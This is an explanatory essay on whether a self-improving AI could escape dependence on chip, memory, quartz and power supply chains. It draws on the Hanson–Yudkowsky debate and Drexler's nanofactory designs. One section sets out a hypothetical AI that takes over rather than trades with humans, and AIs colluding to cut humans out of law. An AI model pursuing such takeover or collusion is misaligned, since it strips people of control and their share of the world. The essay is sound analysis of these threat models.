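# Whether an intelligence explosion can bypass supply chains, and what nanotechnology would change

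## What a self-improving AI needs from the rest of the economy

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then design a still better machine, and so on.

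A self-improving AI depends on more than its design. It runs on chips, which need electricity, and both depend on a supply chain, meaning the network of mines, plants, tools, carriers and skilled people behind a finished product. Even an AI that had rewritten all of its own software would still have to buy these things or find a way to make them. People who think about the future of AI have disagreed for nearly two decades about how much that matters. If the dependence is deep and lasting, no single AI project could race far ahead of the economy that supplies it, but one might if a capable enough AI could escape the dependence.

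A local takeoff occurs when one project grows so much faster than everyone else that it comes to outweigh the rest of the world. An intelligence explosion need not be local, since many companies could take part in it and trade their results. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes "local" from "distributed" intelligence explosions in a technical paper. Autarky means producing everything one needs without trading with outsiders. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". She means a set of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that keep them running, which together would let the AIs go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died.

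Autarky is independence from outside trade, whereas self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense is independence from humans. A worldwide population of AIs that traded parts with one another would satisfy Cotra's definition even if no group among them made everything it used. A company of people and machines that bought nothing from outside would be autarkic but would still collapse without its people. Cotra's milestone depends on what AIs actually do as well as what they are able to do, so an AI that could run a power station does not count if humans still run the power stations.

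### From quartz to a running data centre

The silicon in a chip comes from ordinary silica, such as quartzite. Schnebele (2026), in *Silicon*, a yearly U.S. Geological Survey summary, judges that most producing countries have enough silica for many decades. Smelters turn it into silicon metal. China accounted for almost 80% of world output of silicon materials in 2025, a figure that includes the alloys used in steelmaking. Chipmakers need a far purer form, polysilicon, which refiners make in one grade for solar panels and a stricter one for semiconductors. Three companies made polysilicon of either grade in the United States in 2025. A fourth plant, which already had a buyer, announced at the end of 2024 that it was giving up because it had failed to reach the quality and volumes the buyer required.

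The next step requires high-purity quartz, a second and much rarer mineral. Manufacturers make wafers, the thin discs on which chips are built, by melting polysilicon in a crucible, drawing out a large crystal and slicing it. The crucible is made from high-purity quartz because impurities in it would contaminate the melt. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026), the Geological Survey's companion summary, reports that two companies produced this quartz in the United States in 2025, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. At least one of them ships its product overseas for further processing. Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia also produce some, and in April 2025 China announced reserves of more than 35 million tons. In early tests, the Chinese material reached 99.995% to 99.998% purity, compared with more than 99.999% for quartz from Spruce Pine.

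Goodin finds no economic substitute for high-purity quartz in most of its uses. Factories can grow quartz crystal that can replace the mined kind, but it costs about $200,000 a tonne before any cutting, while mined high-purity quartz sold for between $500 and $12,000 a tonne in 2025. The reliance on a few mines is therefore at least partly a matter of price. A buyer willing to pay far more might avoid it, though the growers probably use some natural quartz as feedstock.

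In 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce estimated that five companies held over 80% of the market for silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. NIST, the American standards agency, says about 90% of silicon wafers come from East Asia. The U.S. government has awarded up to $406 million to subsidiaries of one of the five companies, GlobalWafers, towards new plants in Texas and Missouri.

The next step, lithography, prints the circuit. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film, and the plant then etches or deposits material where the pattern fell. The plant repeats this many times to build up the chip's layers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it.

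The plant that houses these machines, called a fab, is among the most expensive kinds of factory. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an older essay on the industry, puts the cost of a new fab at about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, before adjusting for inflation. Companies dropped out as the price rose. By a 2012 count, twenty manufacturers could produce chips at the 130-nanometre generation, but only five could at the 22/20-nanometre generation. The essay also reports that one fab draws 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity and that some contain more than 40 miles of pipe for ultrapure water. A new memory-chip plant now costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to become operational, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

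According to TechInsights' industry newsletter *The Chip Insider*, making a chip takes about three months, designing one takes three years, and bringing a fab from concept to volume production takes five. An AI good at engineering would presumably shorten the design time first, since most of that work happens on computers. It is much less obvious how far it could shorten the five years for a fab.

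An AI chip needs three main components, and the research group Epoch AI has tracked who makes and who buys each of them. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) they are:

- logic wafers, which carry the circuits that do the calculating, and which come from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker;
- high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which holds data close to those circuits and delivers it very fast, and which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States;
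- advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a single unit, and which TSMC also does.

HBM consists of ordinary memory chips stacked and wired together. Sharma (2026) reports in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* that Micron stacks 12 to 16 layers, and that each bit of HBM uses manufacturing capacity that could have produced about three bits of conventional memory. TSMC packages the logic chip and the memory stacks by placing them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional methods cannot fit enough connections between them.

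A finished chip then goes into a server, and the server into a building with networking equipment, electricity and cooling. These needs extend into the general economy. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that data centres draw on an external grid, that people run the grid's power plants, and that the grid has countless parts that break and need replacing. The processors wear out too. AI Impacts puts their working life at about five to seven years, so an AI that stopped buying hardware would lose most of its machines within a decade unless it found a way to make them last longer.

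### Shortages in 2026

These stages do not all run short at once. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main limit on AI chips from late 2024 to early 2025, when four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. The pressure eased as TSMC expanded during 2025, which suggests that packaging capacity can grow faster than a five-year fab schedule would imply. Memory then became the bottleneck, and in the second half of 2025 the same four companies consumed almost the entire world supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase.

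By contrast, the four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity in 2024 and 2025, with phones, PCs and networking chips taking much of the rest. A designer who wanted more logic wafers could outbid a phone maker for them without waiting for anyone to build a plant. Epoch AI expects this to get harder in the next few years as AI chips move to the newest production process and take up more of its capacity.

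A rich buyer can quickly get more of a scarce good by taking a larger share of what the world already makes, but raising the total takes years. AI companies have almost no one left to outbid for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so they can get more quickly only if memory makers convert lines that now produce ordinary memory.

CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* (2026) cites estimates that data centres will consume 50% to 70% of all memory chips produced that year. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together control about 95% of global supply. The biggest cloud companies pay the higher prices and receive priority. Dell, Lenovo, Apple and Microsoft have blamed the shortage for higher prices on their own products. Carmakers are especially vulnerable because they take a long time to qualify a part from a new supplier.

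By October 2026 the shortage had made SK hynix one of the most profitable companies in the world. SK hynix (2026) reported a third-quarter operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, around $62 billion, on revenue of 104.6 trillion won. It had signed long-term supply agreements with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. On the earnings call it described its output as effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). The company also estimates that demand for HBM is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), a Romanian report drawing on Reuters.

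Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because the newest processes are technically difficult and new plants take a long time to build. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory-products company, is somewhat more hopeful. He expects the worst to run through mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to balance demand before late 2028 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Analysts cited in Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* estimate that supply will meet only about 60% of HBM demand at the end of 2027. They estimate that manufacturers would need to raise annual output by roughly 12% over two years to close the gap, but one research firm projects growth of about 7.5%.

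The longest of these forecasts call for some caution, because SK hynix is selling contracts that typically run for five years, and customers have more reason to sign them if they believe the shortage will last that long. The industry's history also suggests a shorter shortage. Fortune (2026) quoted an observer of the memory business who expects the pattern of the past sixty years to repeat, in which companies rush to add capacity while prices are high, the new capacity arrives all at once, and prices crash. Even then, relief would have to wait for the new plants, which Fortune did not expect to reach volume production before late 2027 or 2028. Optimists and pessimists disagree about what happens after the plants open, but neither group thinks that money can produce much more memory before then. Epoch AI notes reports that large customers have proposed to pay for SK hynix's new production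 lines, including the ASML machines.

Electricity is the other widespread constraint, and it now limits where companies can put new data centres and how soon they can switch them on. Power stations and transmission lines take years to plan and build, and unlike chips, which can be shipped to a data centre, electricity has to be available at the site.

### Three meanings of "bypass"

People who say an AI could bypass supply chains may mean any of three different things. Cotra's essay in Planned Obsolescence touches on all three while describing how a self-sufficient population of AIs might grow.

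AIs could grow without new hardware by making their own code more efficient. They could also distil themselves, which means training a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one does, so that more copies fit on the same chips. While these gains last, the five years needed to build a fab would not limit growth. Cotra expects that the AIs would eventually use up the pure software improvements and have to expand physically. How much they could gain before then is a large and separate question.

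Another kind of bypass keeps the supply chain but replaces the people in it. Robots under AI control would mine the quartz, make the wafers, operate the lithography machines, and put up the buildings and power plants. Every stage described above would still exist, but none would depend on human workers, including those whose skills nobody has written down. Thousands of automated firms could buy from each other much as firms do now, so one project would not have to own everything.

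The most radical possibility is to replace the supply chain with a different way of making things. Cotra imagines that AIs might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. The more familiar proposal is the nanofactory, a machine that would make many kinds of product, including copies of itself, by positioning individual atoms or molecules. Nanofabrication here means building in this way, as distinct from the lithography in today's fabs, which also produces nanometre-scale features but by shining light on a wafer. A shortage of Korean memory chips or North Carolina quartz would no longer matter much to the owner of a working nanofactory.

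The argument over whether self-improvement could let one project break away took its present form in late 2008, in a series of blog posts by the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves its own tools in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. About two weeks later, Yudkowsky argued that a nanofactory would contain its own supply chain and so make races between rivals far less stable. Hanson responded on 27 November with passages from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", in which he argued that futurists habitually underestimate how much every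 part of a modern economy depends on the others.

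## The case that production is too interdependent for one project to break away

Hanson wrote *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), the essay he used against Yudkowsky, nine years before their debate, and revised it in 2001. He argued that people who, like him, expected enormous changes over the next century shared a bias toward neglecting interdependence. He found this bias in visions of space colonies, nanofactories, human-level AI and a local takeoff, which he called a "local singularity".

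### Why connected groups outgrow isolated ones

Economic dependence on strangers is recent. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and a human body needs little more than food, water, air and some warmth. Early humans lived in bands of a few dozen who divided the work and came to rely on one another, but until a few centuries ago most such groups needed little from outsiders. Then towns began to specialise, followed by regions and whole countries. Factories now assemble goods from parts made far away, using materials from still other places. People pay for all this shipping because specialisation gains them much more than the transport costs, and because specialists who work near one another improve faster.

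Hanson accepts that new technology will make small isolated groups more capable, but he argues that they will still fall behind small groups that trade, which will have the same technology and can also buy whatever everyone else has learned to make. For example, each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, but a richer world can spend more on the problem. A group that left the world economy would have to pay for all the research itself. He adds that when regions had little contact with one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly, though he cites no data for this.

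He explains the bias by evolution. Human minds developed in nearly self-sufficient bands, and he suspects futurists unconsciously picture future society as one of these bands with better tools. He sees the same bias in the public's willingness to restrict foreign trade. His clearest example is space colonies. Because launching cargo costs so much, people who expect colonies soon have to imagine settlements that make nearly everything on site. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica, but hardly anyone wants to build one there.

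He accepts that high levels of autarky are physically possible, but questions whether anyone will find them worthwhile. Similarly, very few of the many people who daydream about dropping out and living on a tropical island actually do it.

The evolutionary diagnosis is weak evidence by itself, because explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Hanson acknowledges this when he warns that each side can accuse the other of bias. The comparison of costs and benefits is a stronger argument, but its result could be different for an AI project than for a person dreaming of an island. Specialisation helps people partly because each person can master only a few trades. An AI that could copy a trained skill to any number of machines would lose less by doing everything itself, although it would still miss the savings from large plants. A project that expected rivals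 or governments to cut off its supplies might also accept a large loss of efficiency in exchange for independence.

Hanson's forecasts about AI have held up less well than his economics. He counted software with broad, human-like common sense among the dreams of autarky, and he thought software might collectively become much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for a human in conversation. Large language models now have much of that breadth. But the companies that build them depend on Korean memory and Taiwanese packaging, so general software has not made its owners less reliant on suppliers.

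### What a nanofactory would have to automate

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the nanofactory, which he came to picture as a refrigerator-sized machine fed with a few standard chemicals. Hanson calls such a machine a "genie" and argues that it needs more than control over atoms. Given a design specifying where each atom goes, the machine would have to work out how to manufacture it, set up the equipment, check the output, deal with waste and recover from errors, all without human help. Hanson concluded that this would take AI far more advanced than anything available when he wrote. An intelligence explosion might produce such an AI, but it would have to do so on hardware from ordinary factories.

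Even full automation would not necessarily make manufacturing local. In "Whither Manufacturing?", one of his posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson compared visions of home nanofactories to 1970s forecasts about computing. Many people then expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because calculation was cheaper on big machines. They overlooked the administrative hassle of sharing, which people bought personal computers to avoid. Hanson thought nanotechnology enthusiasts had drawn too broad a lesson from the success of personal computers and now assumed that everything would become personal and local.

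The best size for a plant depends on several things. When a plant processes bulk materials, its capacity rises roughly with the volume of its equipment, while the cost of building and running the equipment rises roughly with its surface area. A tank twice as long, wide and high holds eight times as much but costs only about four times as much, so the cost per tonne roughly halves. But a few large plants must ship their products further, and small local plants can deliver sooner and offer more variety. Politics can push in either direction. For example, governments sometimes favour local production to avoid depending on foreigners. Producers often do not know exactly how they achieve their quality, which makes it hard to write the process down for a machine or move it elsewhere.

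A reader in *[SEQ RERUN] Whither Manufacturing?*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, put more weight on speed. A nearby general-purpose plant could deliver within hours, and nobody would need to warehouse finished goods. The reader imagined one or two such plants in every small city, because licence fees and regulation would keep them out of people's garages. Even after this large change in manufacturing, each plant would still serve many customers and use designs from all over the world.

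Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether automation would bring production together in one place. Yudkowsky expected human operators to supervise larger and larger systems until, in some cases, nobody was needed. Hanson agreed that automation would increase gradually, but pointed out that different groups could each automate one part and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky compared this to computing, where sending data cost almost nothing, yet a typical computer did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors. Computing has since moved towards Hanson's side of that comparison, because AI now runs mostly on specialised chips in large data centres.

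Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, separated the assumptions that enthusiasts usually bundle together. He arranged them so that each scenario adds something to the one before:

- Manufacturers can place some atoms where they want them, which may bring better computers and sensors and perhaps tiny medical implants.
- General-purpose plants replace most specialised ones, provided that the savings on design and retooling outweigh the extra time, energy and materials they use.
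- Small, almost fully automated plants in or near people's homes do most manufacturing. Transport and production labour nearly vanish as costs, but energy, materials, waste disposal, plant rental, design, marketing and regulation remain.
- The plants become so cheap that they mostly stand idle, as home computers do. Design, marketing and regulation then account for most of what a product costs, as they do for software and music.
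- A plant can make a copy of itself in much less than a year.

Hanson sees a danger of one group breaking away only in the last scenario. He writes that self-reproduction could give the first commercial or military power to achieve it a "large and sudden" cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on how expensive ordinary production was just beforehand. Its suddenness would depend on the copying time, the length of the group's lead and whether it already had designs that made good use of the new plants. Hanson therefore accepts much of what Yudkowsky says would follow from a self-copying factory, but doubts that one will arrive abruptly in a world that has none of the intermediate steps.

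He makes the same point about timing in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He agrees that mature nanotechnology would probably shorten supply chains and reduce long-distance trade. But he finds no argument in Drexler's work that it would arrive suddenly, beyond the fact that people who already had it could do many things quickly. Industry eventually produced jets that can circle the world in a day or so, but that never meant the first industrial country could conquer the world. He guessed that researchers had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and that the rest would take one to three centuries. At a steady pace, his percentages imply a slightly shorter wait of about 60 to 240 years. Either figure assumes that human researchers keep doing the work, as a commenter on the post objected. That assumption would no longer hold in an intelligence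 explosion.

Chris Phoenix, who also wrote about molecular manufacturing, raised another objection in *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003), arguing that technologies need not all improve at the same speed. Computers improved rapidly after the invention of the transistor, and could not have done so with vacuum tubes. His example shows that one field can advance much faster than the others, but the resulting computer industry was spread across many firms and kept buying from the rest of the economy.

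Producing goods also involves costs that no factory removes. In 1996 a member of an internet mailing list claimed that molecular manufacturing would let any individual drop out of the global economy. Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, replied that businesses also spend money on inventing, retooling for and marketing products. In *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, Hanson added that free public designs might be much worse than private ones, that a landowner might have to pay taxes or buy protection, and that most people might prefer a city to an isolated plot full of gadgets. A plausible argument might answer any one of these difficulties, but he asked how likely it was that all of them would be resolved favourably. The preference for cities would matter little to an AI, but design quality and the cost of defence would matter a great deal.

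### What free manufacturing would be worth

Hanson's essay estimated, using figures from around 2000, that manufacturing took about 15% of GDP and the physical capital used in manufacturing about 5%. These shares put a rough ceiling on the value of nanofactories. Nanotechnology could directly make only the physical capital cheap. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap as well would take a genie, with its complete automation.

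Suppose people buy everything in fixed proportions, so the economy produces identical bundles of goods and services. If a bundle costs 100 today and manufacturing accounts for 15 of that, free manufacturing cuts the price to 85. The same resources then produce 100/85, or about 1.18, times as many bundles. If only manufacturing capital becomes free, which accounts for 5 of the 15, the multiple is 100/95, or about 1.05. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years. At that pace, ordinary growth would produce the larger gain in about three and a half years and the smaller one in just over a year.

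Economists have a more general version of this calculation for production networks, the webs of firms and industries that buy from one another. According to a result known as Hulten's theorem, a small improvement in one industry's productivity raises GDP by

percentage rise in GDP ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage rise in its productivity.

If carmakers' sales equal 4% of GDP and they learn to make 1% more cars from the same inputs, GDP rises by about 0.04%. The theorem assumes a competitive economy without distortions and a fixed supply of labour and other basic resources. It uses the industry's total sales rather than its contribution to GDP because a better process also saves on the parts and materials the industry buys. A sector that contributes 15% of GDP could easily have sales worth 30% of GDP, so Hanson's share can understate the value of a small improvement that saves on everything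 manufacturers use.

The theorem does not hold for very large improvements. Their effect depends on how easily people can use more of the thing that has become cheap in place of everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If an input's price falls by 1% relative to the others and its use rises by 0.5% relative to theirs, σ is 0.5. When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements. If a part of the economy with cost share *s* becomes completely free and σ is the same throughout, output rises by a factor of

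(1 / (1 − *s*))^(1 / (1 − σ)).

The multiples above for Hanson's shares assume fixed proportions, meaning σ is zero. The next table adds a case with some substitution.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output multiple, fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Output multiple, some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 15% | 1.18 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

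The ceiling rises as σ approaches 1, and there is no ceiling at 1 or above. So the modest figure of 1.18 depends on manufactured goods being poor substitutes for everything else people want, such as medical care or a house in a good location. It also assumes that people and equipment released from manufacturing are equally useful in other work, and that cheap manufacturing neither lowers costs elsewhere nor makes new kinds of product possible.

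*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same limit in terms of bottlenecks. Production needs land, energy, materials, many kinds of skilled labour, distribution and regulatory approval, and a huge improvement in one of these usually adds only a little to the final output. Hanson argued that even if generating electricity became almost free, the short-term effect would be small, because most of the price consumers pay covers delivery. He concluded that a single technology could cause explosive growth only if it greatly improved nearly every form of capital, raising the return even on the worst investment that anyone still thought worth making.

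Complementary inputs also make it dangerous for a project to leave the economy. When σ is below 1, output falls towards zero as the supply of any one input falls towards zero, even if the others are plentiful. A project that could make everything in its data centres except high-bandwidth memory would still have to buy the memory or redesign its chips to do without it, however cheaply it could make everything else.

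However, the ceiling holds only while nanofactories can't supply most of the economy. A machine that can make almost anything can also make solar panels, computers and robots. Hanson uses a standard figure of about a third of income for non-human capital, leaving roughly two-thirds for people's work and skills. If machines supplied all of that labour for free, the fixed-proportions multiple would be 3. Making manufacturing capital free as well would raise it to about 3.5. If the machines also supplied energy, buildings and computing, the remaining costs might be mainly land, raw materials and whatever people insisted on getting from other people. The last rows of the table would then apply. Hanson's two percentages show that cheap manufacturing alone would not transform the economy, but they don't limit what a general-purpose AI with a nanofactory could do.

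Each multiple in the table is also a one-time increase. It leaves out machines making more machines, which Hanson himself expects to drive very fast growth.

### Fast growth without a breakaway

Hanson expects a faster economic transformation than most economists do. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he divides human history into three eras of steady growth. The economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Farming sped growth up by a factor of about 250, and industry by a factor of about 67. Another similar acceleration would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. Hanson suggests a month or less, and expects the change within roughly a century. Two or three past transitions are weak evidence for the size or date of the next, but he also proposes a mechanism.

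Factories can already produce new physical capital very quickly, typically doubling it in a few weeks to a few months, but the number of human workers grows slowly. Extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so growth today has to come mainly from innovation. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, labour and machines would increase together. Economists describe this with the AK model:

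output = *A* × *K*,

where *K* is the stock of capital, now including artificial workers, and *A* is the output that each unit of capital yields. If the economy reinvests a fraction *s* of its output, capital grows at the rate *sA*, minus wear. Because *A* does not fall as *K* rises, growth never slows for lack of workers. Standard growth theory makes it plausible, according to Hanson, that such an economy could double every month or so. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year, and he expects the new era to last only a year or so before something else changes.

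This fits the condition he set in 1998. Almost every investment project uses labour, so a cheap substitute for workers, unlike cheap electricity, would raise returns on nearly all of them.

In the same post, Hanson argues that this explosion would come before any intelligence explosion. He says people can imagine thousands of feedback loops, but very few have ever changed the world's growth rate, so the idea that smarter machines will design still smarter ones needs strong extra support. If that loop cannot start until machines are at least as intelligent as people, machines could already be taking over people's jobs by then. The order is less certain than he suggests, because an AI might be able to do the work of AI researchers before robots could do the work of electricians, and it could improve its software before factories had artificial workers.

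Hanson expects the gains to be shared. In a post from his debate with Yudkowsky, he lists factors that determine how far the best competitor can pull ahead of the others. When firms buy from each other, a winner's success also enriches its suppliers. When information leaks, rivals copy the leader, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. He thinks farming and industry produced less one-sided outcomes than earlier transitions mainly because information had begun to leak more.

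Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team showed the public the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, in 1968. Engelbart understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team spent years using them that way. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the loop of tools improving tools was too weak, because Engelbart's tools did not rewrite their users' brains.

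They also disagreed about whether AI projects could share what they learned. Yudkowsky thought that AI systems were too different to exchange knowledge easily. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then converge on common standards, and that developers who insist on odd designs tend to lose.

Even where projects can share their improvements, sharing may not stop one of them from breaking away. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of technological landscape. Where progress is smooth, nobody takes over even if every project keeps its results secret. On a steeper slope, a secretive leader can pull away, but trading improvements keeps the competitors close together. Where there are cliffs, a project can share everything until a certain date and then overtake everyone with one more discovery. He places AI among the cliffs and nanotechnology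 probably on the slope. Interdependence is a good defence on the slope, but at a cliff it helps only if the project still needs supplies from others after its discovery, so it matters a great deal how quickly an AI could replace its suppliers.

### An AI that does not want to trade

Hanson's argument assumes that a project will keep trading as long as trade benefits it more than isolation. An AI might also consider a third option, taking what it wants. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that has no concern for people and acquires nanotechnology before anyone else. He gave it a payoff of 10 for sharing the technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe, so it would take over. Trade with humans would still benefit the AI in this example, but not enough to protect them.

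The payoffs are illustrative, and the example assumes that the AI can already take over. Hanson focused on this assumption. He granted that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight rather than trade. But he said that people can describe any important technology as a war for total victory, and that the description can come true simply because enough of them believe it. He said Yudkowsky needed a separate argument to show that AI would be far more one-sided than every earlier technology, and he had not yet seen one that persuaded him.

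Hanson also considered a world in which many AIs are much more capable than people. He argued that future beings would probably keep limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to preserve peace among themselves. Humans who owned some of this property would receive a tiny fraction of future income even if they produced nothing, and in so rich an economy that would be ample. Yudkowsky doubted that a society of truly selfish agents could hold together. Hanson replied that economists understand well how such agents cooperate, and that they might need somewhat more policing, but not vastly more.

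Yudkowsky worried that AIs would cooperate too well, since they could keep contracts with one another and jointly cut humans out of the legal system. Hanson's point about selfish agents explains why an economy of AIs might function, but not why those AIs would include people who have nothing they need. His case for interdependence is therefore a better reason to expect that no single AI project will outgrow all the others than to expect that humans will keep their share. Suppliers have leverage over a customer that cannot replace them, and people lose this leverage once machines can do their work, even if every machine still depends on a worldwide network of other machines.

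## The case that nanofabrication would let one project make everything itself

Yudkowsky's case that one project could break away from the rest begins with a factory that can copy itself, the one scenario in which Hanson also saw a danger. A project with a machine that could make chips, solar panels and more machines like itself would need few outside suppliers. Drexler had worked out how such a machine might operate long before Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about it, and much of the case depends on those details.

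### Building with single molecules

Drexler presented the idea to general readers in a 1986 book, reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023). In the opening chapter, he divides technology into two styles. Bulk technology, which ranges from flint axes to silicon chips, moves atoms in huge groups, while molecular technology would handle them individually.

Cells already do something like this. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA, much as an automatic lathe cuts metal according to a program on tape. The finished proteins fold into parts that do mechanical work, including the rotary motors that drive bacteria through water. Biologists have taken ribosomes apart into more than fifty molecules and mixed them in test tubes, where they reassembled into working ribosomes. Drexler took the ribosome as proof that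 people could program molecular machines to build complicated molecules.

Protein is a poor engineering material, though, because it stops working when it dries out, freezes or cooks. Drexler expected engineers to use protein machines to build tougher ones, such as an enzyme-like device that grows a diamond fibre by adding carbon atoms to a small spot, layer by layer. The tougher machines would work by mechanosynthesis, which means forming chemical bonds at chosen sites by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. He called such a machine an assembler. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes his claim that assemblers could "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". Chemists have disputed that claim, and nobody has yet built an assembler.

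In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler recalls that "nanotechnology" originally meant mass fabrication with atomic precision. The word lost that meaning when research money went to nanomaterials, which are inert products of ordinary processing. Most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology doesn't fit the original definition.

Freitas and Merkle's survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) reprints Drexler's 1986 description of an assembler, a box smaller than a living cell with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in molecules, some as fuel and others carrying atoms for the workpiece. A device reads a molecular tape, and each instruction moves the arm or changes the tool at its tip. The arm presses a molecule against the right spot, where a chemical reaction bonds it in place.

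To copy itself, the machine would also need extra arms, a chemical processor and a simple computer. Drexler put the total at less than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms per second, the machine would finish a copy in a thousand seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. After ten hours of doubling there would be more than 68 billion copies. If they were mostly carbon, together they would weigh about a milligram. Another thirty doublings, taking a little over eight hours, would bring their weight to more than a ton.

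### Why small machines are fast

Drexler's speeds look less strange once the size of the machines comes in. If the tip of an arm always moves at the same speed, an arm half as long finishes each stroke in half the time. For a machine of length *L* that handles parts in proportion to its own size:

strokes per second ∝ 1/*L*

mass handled per stroke ∝ *L*³

the machine's own mass ∝ *L*³

time to handle its own mass ∝ *L*³ ÷ (*L*³ × 1/*L*) = *L*

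A machine a million times shorter therefore handles its own weight in parts a million times sooner. An arm that places single atoms handles much smaller parts than this rule assumes, but it is still quick. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) describes a later Drexler arm of four million atoms. Its tip moves at only a centimetre per second, but each stroke covers ten nanometres, so it makes a million placements per second. At one atom per placement, the arm would take about four seconds to place as many atoms as it contains, not counting its base, power supply and controls.

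Phoenix calculates in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that a single arm, even working at a million atoms per second, would take more than a billion years to make one gram of product. Making anything large enough to pick up therefore requires vast numbers of arms working in parallel and some way to combine what they make.

### From loose replicators to a factory

Drexler's solution, in his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, was a factory in which each arm or mill does one job. Together they make the parts for another factory, so no single device has to be able to copy itself.

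Freitas and Merkle describe how the machine would run. It takes in a solution of small organic molecules, sorts them and turns them to face the right way. Mills, which repeat one fixed operation at high speed, join the molecules into blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Programmable arms then combine the blocks into bigger pieces, and larger, slower arms combine those, through ten stages in all. Ten stages are enough because each can greatly increase the size of the pieces. A robot could assemble a car from a thousand pieces, each made by smaller robots from a thousand smaller pieces, and ten such levels would reach down to molecules.

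Ralph Merkle proposed a simpler arrangement in which every stage joins eight blocks into one that is twice as wide. Getting from a nanometre to a metre this way takes about thirty stages. The number of stages adds little delay, since each one works about twice as fast as the next. If the last stage takes a minute, all thirty take less than two minutes.

Drexler calculated that a desktop system weighing about a kilogram could make a kilogram of product, about 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. If it could make all its own components, it could also copy itself in about an hour. Raw materials would be the main production cost, and Freitas and Merkle estimate that they would cost roughly $0.10 to $0.50 per kilogram. Their estimate excludes development, distribution and any costs the law imposes. It also assumes a mature industry, so it is little guide to the cost of the first machine.

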